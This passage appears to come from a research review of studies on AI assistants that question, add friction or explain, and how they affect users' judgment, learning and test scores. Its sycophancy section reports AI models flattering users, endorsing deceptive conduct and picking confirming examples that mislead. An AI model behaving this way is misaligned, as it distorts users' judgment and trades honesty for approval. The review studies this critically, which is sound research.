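People choosing ingredients for a small payment may also have less patience than people making an important decision. In *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may accept systems that demand more thought, while consumers usually abandon them. The meal experiment did not test this prediction, since participants could not leave for an easier system. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) advises some caution about claims that a small nudge to think has a big effect.

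An assistant may be able to improve people's judgment without making them wait or answer questions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice differs from the one a person is predicted to make. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved the decisions people later made without AI more than ordinary explanations did, and decisions made with the AI were no less accurate. Comparing questions with poor explanations may therefore make questions look more useful than they are.

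### Explanations turned into questions

Suppose someone argues that a policy must be bad because one town that tried it went bankrupt. An assistant could explain that one case doesn't prove a general rule, or it could ask, "If one town went bankrupt, does it follow that every town would?" The question gives the same hint but lets the user draw the conclusion.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) compared these two approaches with giving no feedback. Their 204 participants judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Those who received questions recognized flawed statements significantly better than those who received explanations or no feedback. According to the project description from the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, questions also made people more inclined to check other sources.

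This is some of the best evidence that asking can improve judgment more than telling, because both kinds of feedback came from an AI. But the AI was always right, so the experiment shows that questions can help people follow good reasoning and leaves open whether they would help people reject a bad suggestion. A mistaken assistant could also ask questions that point people to the wrong conclusion. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions like those in the experiment to designers as an example, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with real users.

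A more recent experiment had a much less encouraging result. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false. After an initial guess, participants could ask for advice and change their answer. The advice came in eight styles, including a direct statement of the key fact, a step-by-step explanation and a Socratic question. Some styles were deliberately misleading or absurd.

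Across all styles, accuracy rose from 56% before the advice to 72% after it. The direct statements and step-by-step explanations helped most, while the Socratic questions produced no significant improvement. People also spent 18 seconds longer on each claim with the questions than with the direct statements.

One claim was that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS. The direct advice would have been that Knight co-founded Nike, but the Socratic advice was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" That question is little help to someone who doesn't know the answer. Danry and colleagues' questions contained information about the flaw, which may explain why they worked better.

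Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which advice helped. The style they liked most, which surrounded the relevant information with extra context, did not significantly improve accuracy. Direct statements and Socratic questions both ranked in the middle, with no reliable difference between them, even though only the direct statements helped. Some participants complained about advice that ended in questions, but a company that trained an assistant on these rankings would have had little reason to prefer direct statements.

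Sabouri and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. Each style of advice appeared with only five claims, the same five for everyone, so a style could look bad because its claims were hard. About two-thirds of the claims were false, so advice could raise accuracy just by making people more suspicious. This may be why even the absurd advice seemed to help. Confidence rose after every style of advice, including those that did not improve accuracy.

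The questions might work better if they drew on knowledge of the subject. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), von Davier, Lee and colleagues look back on two tools they built. One discusses art and might ask whether learning that a painting dates from a revolution changes a person's view of it. The other asks software developers about privacy risks in their plans. Thirteen people tried the art tool and 12 tried the AI version of the privacy tool.

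Some users said the questions brought up things they had not considered. Others were mildly frustrated because they expected answers, and experts sometimes found the questions condescending. Von Davier and colleagues speculate that general questions such as "Why?" would have prompted less reflection, but they did not test any. Their observations can help researchers design an experiment but can't replace one.

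### Access that users have to earn

During a delay, people may look at their phones instead of thinking. The experiment in *Who Thinks First?* compared making people wait with making them contribute something. Its 398 participants wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day workweek, using summaries of four sources. Then, without help, they judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Half misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

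One group had a standard chatbot that would write text on request. A second group had a chatbot that only guided the writer until a language model found a position and at least one supporting point in the draft. After that, the chatbot would also write text. The researchers call this Engage-to-Unlock. A third group had the same guiding chatbot, but its writing feature unlocked after the same delays as in the second group, regardless of what each person had written. A fourth group had no AI.

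| | No AI | Standard chatbot | Earned access | Equal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time writing (minutes) | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Average time judging passages (minutes) | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Average number of messages to the chatbot | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the chatbot | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People who had to earn access did not judge the passages significantly more accurately. Average accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The earned-access group spotted and correctly diagnosed 44% of all the flawed passages, compared with 38% for the standard chatbot group and 45% for the equal-delay group. These differences could be due to chance. When people spotted a flaw, those with earned access identified its type more often than those with the standard chatbot (90% compared with 78%), but this comparison leaves out the flaws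 they missed.

The clearest benefit was speed, as the earned-access group judged the passages almost five minutes faster than the standard-chatbot group and almost three minutes faster than the equal-delay group. The researchers think that working out a position before getting text from the chatbot helped people understand the sources better. If that explains the speed, people who wrote the whole essay without AI should also have been fast, but they took 21 minutes. Something else about the guiding chatbot or the unlocking process may have made the difference.

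The comparison with an equal delay is also weaker than it appears. The researchers recruited the equal-delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a software fault prevented 14 of its 94 members from receiving their scheduled unlock. Many of the others gained access before they had done much, and 16 still had an empty draft.

Participants rated the effort of using earned access at 5.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 for the standard chatbot. But they did not report significantly more frustration or disruption, or less satisfaction with their essays. Even after unlocking the writing feature, fewer than half used it. These results suggest that users may tolerate guidance when they can see how to get past it, although these participants were paid $30 for about an hour and had no other chatbot to use.

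### Friction in every message

Other designs add effort to each exchange. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 24 people wrote short paragraphs without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that were harder to use. One of the six replied only with Socratic questions, and another made users write a tentative answer before it replied. The other four required long prompts, limited each reply to one sentence, hid the reply after 15 seconds, or showed it only while the user held down four keys.

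All six designs increased people's workload, their frustration and their sense that the writing was their own. They also took more time. A paragraph took just over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about six with the one that only asked questions. On average, each design was slower than writing without AI.

After an interview and a page of arithmetic, participants tried to recall what they had written. Their average recall scores, from 0 to 1, were 0.38 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 for those written with the question-only chatbot and 0.88 for those written alone. The questions kept people involved in their writing, but people who wrote alone were faster and remembered at least as much. The experiment did not measure whether the question-only chatbot improved the writing or the thinking behind it, which it would have to do to be worth using.

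Whether the questions helped also depended on what a person wanted. One participant liked being given directions to think in. Another had already settled on an argument and wanted supporting information, and found the continued questions irritating. Some people got around the long-prompt requirement by typing strings of repeated letters, which took extra effort but no extra thought. The design in which people gave a tentative answer first caused the smallest increase in frustration but did not significantly improve recall.

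Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied when people could use a language model and how long they had for the task. According to the summary in *Who Thinks First?*, early access helped people think critically under time pressure but could make them do worse when they had enough time. A likely reason, described in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, is that early access can anchor people to the information and positions they see first. A person with an hour to decide may therefore benefit from thinking alone first, but someone with five minutes may need the model's summary right away.

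### Agreeable chatbots

An assistant can also spare users effort by telling them they are right. In some preference data, raters often reward agreement. The experiments on agreement tested flattery and one-sided information, but not what happens when an assistant asks fewer questions.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice. The models endorsed what users had done 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, comparing agreeable responses with less agreeable ones. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

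The agreeable responses made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated these responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is stronger evidence of a conflict between approval and judgment than the meal experiment, because the same change in the chatbot both raised its ratings and made users less willing to repair the relationship.

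The study is still a limited test of judgment. The researchers measured what people intended to do, and some might have apologized anyway after calming down. A chatbot that hears one side of a real argument also can't know who was right, and the user is sometimes right. But the chatbot still has good reason to ask what the other person would say, and automatically endorsing the user makes them less likely to consider the other person's view.

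In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, also from 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots across three experiments. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbot also led people to rate themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

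People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so asking users whether an assistant is fair would not have revealed the problem. However, a more certain opinion isn't necessarily a worse one, and political questions rarely have known correct answers to check opinions against.

When the researchers separated two parts of agreeableness, they found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and people more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant might therefore be able to stay warm and present both sides without losing all of its appeal.

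### Examples that only confirm a guess

In their 2026 paper *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths adapted a puzzle with a right answer, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In Wason's original version, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule and try to discover it by testing other sequences. Many guess that each number must be two more than the last, and then test only sequences such as 8, 10, 12. These all fit, but the real rule is only that the numbers go up, so 1, 2, 3 would fit too.

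An assistant can make this mistake worse without stating anything false. Suppose the narrow rule allows 10 possible sequences and the broad rule allows 40, including those 10. If the user thinks the assistant picks examples at random from everything the real rule allows, a sequence that fits both rules is four times as likely under the narrow one (1/10 compared with 1/40). Three such examples would increase the user's odds for the narrow rule over the broad one 64-fold. But if the assistant picked the examples to match the user's guess, they would look the same whichever rule was true, so they provide no evidence for either.

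Batista and Griffiths asked 557 participants to discover a rule from examples given by different kinds of AI agents. An ordinary language model with no instruction to be agreeable suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People were five times as likely to discover the rule when the examples were chosen at random from those that fit it.

Of the experiments on agreement, this one is the most relevant to the questions that assistants fail to ask. A user who is sure that the numbers must rise by two needs someone to ask, "Does 1, 2, 3 fit?" The experiment changed the examples and did not test such a question, but it suggests that a useful question would include a case that could prove the user wrong.

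## Usage logs and surveys of everyday use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and supplied the assistant. Usage logs record what people do with an assistant on their own tasks, and in surveys people report how they think while using one.

In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The conversations were a random sample from April 25 to May 9, 2026, after Anthropic had removed fewer than 5% for breaking its usage policies. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, such as how Claude mainly taught the user, and a Claude model answered them for each conversation. The researchers received only totals for groups of similar conversations.

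### How Claude teaches

Shao and colleagues excluded the 30% of conversations in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. Claude taught the user something in 67% of the rest, or about 47% of all conversations.

| Main teaching method | Share of teaching conversations |
|---|---|
| A mixture, with no dominant method | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step demonstration | 17.4% |
| Direct explanation | 12.8% |
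| Examples, analogies and Socratic questioning combined | 8.7% |

Socratic questioning was therefore the main method in at most 8.7% of teaching conversations, or about 4% of all conversations. The true share is probably lower, because the 8.7% also includes examples and analogies.

The mixed category may include some Socratic questions. A conversation could count as mixed if Claude explained a method and then asked the user to try it, or if Claude gave an explanation and an example without asking any questions. The researchers illustrate the category with a programming conversation from a public dataset, in which the assistant explains its code, gives examples and extends the code on request without asking anything.

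These figures fit the idea that assistants usually explain instead of asking questions, but they don't show that training on approval is the reason, or that users would be better off with more questions. Only 15% of the teaching conversations were about academic work, while 18% were about health and lifestyle and 18% were about software development. In a health conversation, for example, someone trying to understand a blood test probably wants an explanation.

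Factors other than the assistant also seem to affect how much people try to understand. Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries using an index of how ready each government is to use AI. Claude taught about equally often in all of them, but users in higher-ranked countries asked for explanations more often (a correlation of 0.54) and used its output directly less often (−0.46). These correlations are uncertain with only 19 countries, and users in different countries may bring different tasks.

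### What users do with the output

Shao and colleagues conclude that people usually direct the work. They report that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or nearly alone in 18%. Users gave up the most control when making presentations, where the AI did most of the work in 59% of conversations, compared with 5% for personal medical guidance.

The category for human-led work is very broad, though. The labeling instructions define it as the AI needing human input to complete the task successfully, and that is true of many conversations where the user does little thinking. For example, a student who pastes in ten homework problems one at a time could count as leading the work.

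The researchers also looked at how people used Claude's output. Most often, people adapted it to their own needs, in 46% of the lowest-stakes tasks and 60% of those at the second-highest of four stakes levels. They used it unchanged in 21% of tasks at the lowest level and 13% at the highest.

But adapting includes refining the output by talking with Claude, so a person who has Claude rewrite a letter three times may count as adapting it without writing any of it themselves. The logs also don't record what happens outside the chat. Someone who reads an answer carefully and closes the window can look the same as someone who copies it without thinking, and people may edit a text after they leave.

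For the highest-stakes tasks, such as legal filings, adapting fell back to 52%, while asking for explanations or further detail rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues describe this shift as closer scrutiny in their results, but in their conclusion they worry that it could weaken human oversight where it matters most. Either could be right, since a person may use an explanation to check a decision or to avoid making one.

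### Mostly accidental friction

Almost half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, which Shao and colleagues define as anything that slows a user's progress toward their goal. Claude caused the friction in 38.6% of these conversations, for example because it couldn't do the task or made something up. The user caused it in 19.4%, nearly always by leaving something out of the request. In the other 42%, an incomplete request and Claude's misreading of it made each other worse.

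Users tried to solve the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In about half of all conversations with friction, they corrected the misunderstanding directly, for instance by pasting in missing text, and 62% of those conversations had a productive outcome. When users checked for a misunderstanding, for example by asking Claude a clarifying question, the outcome was productive 67% of the time.

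Challenging Claude's reasoning was the most successful response, and led to a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases. Rewording the request tended to work less well. But people who challenge an assistant may know more about the subject, so this might not help others as much.

These results don't show that deliberate friction works. Most of the friction was accidental, and the researchers called it productive if it led to something like a clearer request, better output or deeper understanding. In their example, the assistant misunderstood an abbreviation, the user explained it, and the assistant rewrote its answer. This was better than giving up, but the user would have lost less time if the assistant had asked what the abbreviation meant. The friction was therefore not productive in the stricter sense of leaving the user better off than they would have been without it.

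Incomplete requests contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations, or 61% of those with friction. A well-timed clarifying question might have helped in many of them. However, this doesn't establish that Claude should ask more often, because the figures leave out incomplete requests that Claude interpreted correctly. Repeated attempts at clarification also counted as friction, so an assistant that asked about everything could cause a lot of it.

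### How reliable the labels are

The researchers tested each labeling question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At first, the model's labels matched the researchers' labels 56% of the time. The researchers then revised the wording until the labels matched on all the sampled conversations, but this doesn't show how well the questions work on new conversations. Even if a question had produced no errors on ten new conversations, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

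They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the labels weren't nearly all the same. That shows the questions distinguish between conversations in some way, but not that the labels are correct.

The Stanford group was one of three outside teams that worked with Claude data in this way. Anthropic says some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. It adds that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The company could review the papers for accuracy and privacy but agreed not to block inconvenient findings. It has released the combined data for others to study.

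All the conversations came from one company's chat website, and none were with its coding agents. More importantly, the study did not test users to measure learning, although Shao and colleagues write that active engagement goes with greater learning gains.

Another set of logs, from the mathematics platform ALEKS, records how long students spend on each problem. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the researcher Rismanchian argues that students should spend longer on each problem if they use AI as a guide, but the data show them spending less time. This suggests that many students use AI to get answers. Time is an imperfect measure, though, because a good explanation can also help a student finish sooner.

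### Surveys about thinking

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students about how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it, and how they approached their coursework. The quarter who used AI most reported the least reflection, the least need to understand the material and the least critical thinking.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which trust affects use, and both affect these habits. Such a model can estimate the strength of these connections, but the researchers have to choose their direction. Students with little interest in understanding a subject may use AI more for that reason, which could produce much the same data as AI use affecting their habits.

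Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. Some said their effort had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it into their work.

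Some of this trust in AI may have been justified. The researchers would have needed to know whether the AI's output was correct, and whether the worker noticed when it wasn't, to distinguish justified trust from carelessness.

For *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich surveyed and interviewed 666 people. Those who used AI more often tended to score lower on critical thinking, and Gerlich attributed much of this to cognitive offloading. Younger participants depended more on AI and scored lower than older ones.

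An analysis like this can show that the data are consistent with AI use leading to more offloading, and offloading leading to weaker thinking. But Gerlich measured all three at about the same time, so the reverse is also possible. People who find careful thinking difficult may offload more and therefore use more AI. Age and education could also affect all three. Following the same people over time would help distinguish these explanations, especially if researchers measured their thinking before they started using AI.

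People may also misjudge their own thinking, as the students in the Harvard physics classes misjudged their learning. Someone who has read many warnings about AI may report thinking less because they expect AI to have that effect. A heavy user who answers honestly may be describing only how they do routine tasks, which wouldn't show that they had lost the ability to think carefully when it matters.

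FutureEd also describes a survey by the research organization RAND, in which students worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking even as more of them reported using it for schoolwork. This is weak evidence of actual harm but useful evidence about approval. Like the chess players who kept pressing the button and later preferred a version without tips, these students may not fully endorse their own habits.

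### AI use and test scores

Test scores don't depend on students' impressions of their own ability. According to MobileSyrup's *AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* (2026), a study shows that greater reliance on AI is causing teenagers to do worse on academic tests. To support this causal claim, the study would need to rule out the possibility that struggling students are more likely to turn to AI, which could also explain lower scores among heavier users.

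The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports results from PISA 2025, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD. Students who never or almost never used AI to draft texts averaged 509 points in science, compared with 481 for those who did so almost daily. The 28-point difference is roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

Students' results vary with how they use AI. In most countries, students who didn't use chatbots for specific school tasks did better than classmates who did, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. But students who used AI every week to help them learn did about as well as those who didn't use it for that purpose. Those who frequently used AI for learning and had been taught at school to judge its answers did slightly better than students who rarely or never used it.

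The Middlebury experiment, where students mostly used AI for explanations, gives some support to the idea that AI helps when it explains something and does harm when it writes a student's text. The PISA comparison can't establish this, because weaker students may need more help with writing, while students who ask for explanations may care more about learning. The OECD also notes that lessons in judging AI's answers are more common among students from wealthier families. El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) reports the OECD's warning that the results do not prove causation.

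A study of 26,811 Chinese students may offer better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their exam scores fell by 20%, with the worst results after two years. According to The Star, the students also spent less time on homework. If the researchers tracked the same students from before they adopted AI, they could rule out that AI users were weaker students to begin with.

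That still wouldn't rule out the possibility that a student may start using AI because they are losing interest in school or because the work has become too hard, in which case their exam scores might have fallen anyway. The study also concerns the effect of using AI at all, so it doesn't show whether an assistant that asked questions would have done less damage.

### Comparison with the experiments

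The Chinese results resemble those from the Turkish high school, where students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse on the exam. Because the researchers in Turkey assigned the chatbot at random, this agreement is fairly strong evidence that students can get good homework marks while learning less.

Across the logs, surveys and experiments, results also seem to depend on how people use an assistant. PISA students who used AI to help them learn did better than those who had it draft texts every day. In the fractions experiment, people who asked for hints likewise did better than those who took answers. But people chose how to use AI in both cases, so the second result adds less support than it appears to.

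Surveys and experiments also conflict. Heavy users report less thinking and often have lower test scores, but across the randomized experiments that Contractor and Reyes combined, people who had practiced with AI did slightly better when working without it than people who hadn't. Two explanations could both be true. Weaker or less interested students may use AI more, which would make it look harmful in surveys even if it wasn't. Experiments may also be too short to capture the effects of relying on AI every day.

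Claude users also seem more active than many participants in experiments. They used its output unchanged in 13% to 21% of tasks, whereas most people with AI in the corrected fractions experiment used it mainly to get answers. The labels may make Claude users look more active than they were, but a real difference is also plausible, because people have more reason to care about a letter to their landlord than about fractions in an experiment.

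### What happens over years

A person loses very little by getting an answer instead of a question once, but getting answers this way every day for years might make them less able to solve problems or less willing to try. Neither the logs nor the surveys can show whether this happens. Shao and colleagues have about two weeks of conversations and can't follow individual users, and the surveys measured habits and thinking at only one point in time.

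*Who's in Charge?* reports that Claude conversations with the potential to disempower users, which tend to get higher approval ratings, became more common over time. Trends like this in usage logs don't show whether anyone's judgment got worse, because different people may have started using Claude or existing users may have begun to bring it more personal problems.

Illingworth and Austin (2026) conclude in *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?* that no study has yet shown that AI durably changes a learner's judgment. Illingworth had argued that AI changes the people who use it, citing a study based on interviews with 22 professionals in healthcare and the military. Austin objected that the interviews suggest how such a change might happen, but that the study had no comparison group and did not measure anyone repeatedly. Austin is helping to run studies that follow people over time,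 which are still in progress.

The Chinese study covers two years, while the trials of tutors lasted a few months at most. But two years is still short compared with a school career, and exam scores measure only part of what people worry about.

A trial that compared assistants that give answers with assistants that ask questions over several years would be hard to run. Many participants would use other assistants, some would drop out, and companies would replace the models several times before the trial ended. Researchers could learn more from a simpler trial in schools that already provide an assistant. They would randomly choose which classes get a guided tutor and compare all the students' later exam results.
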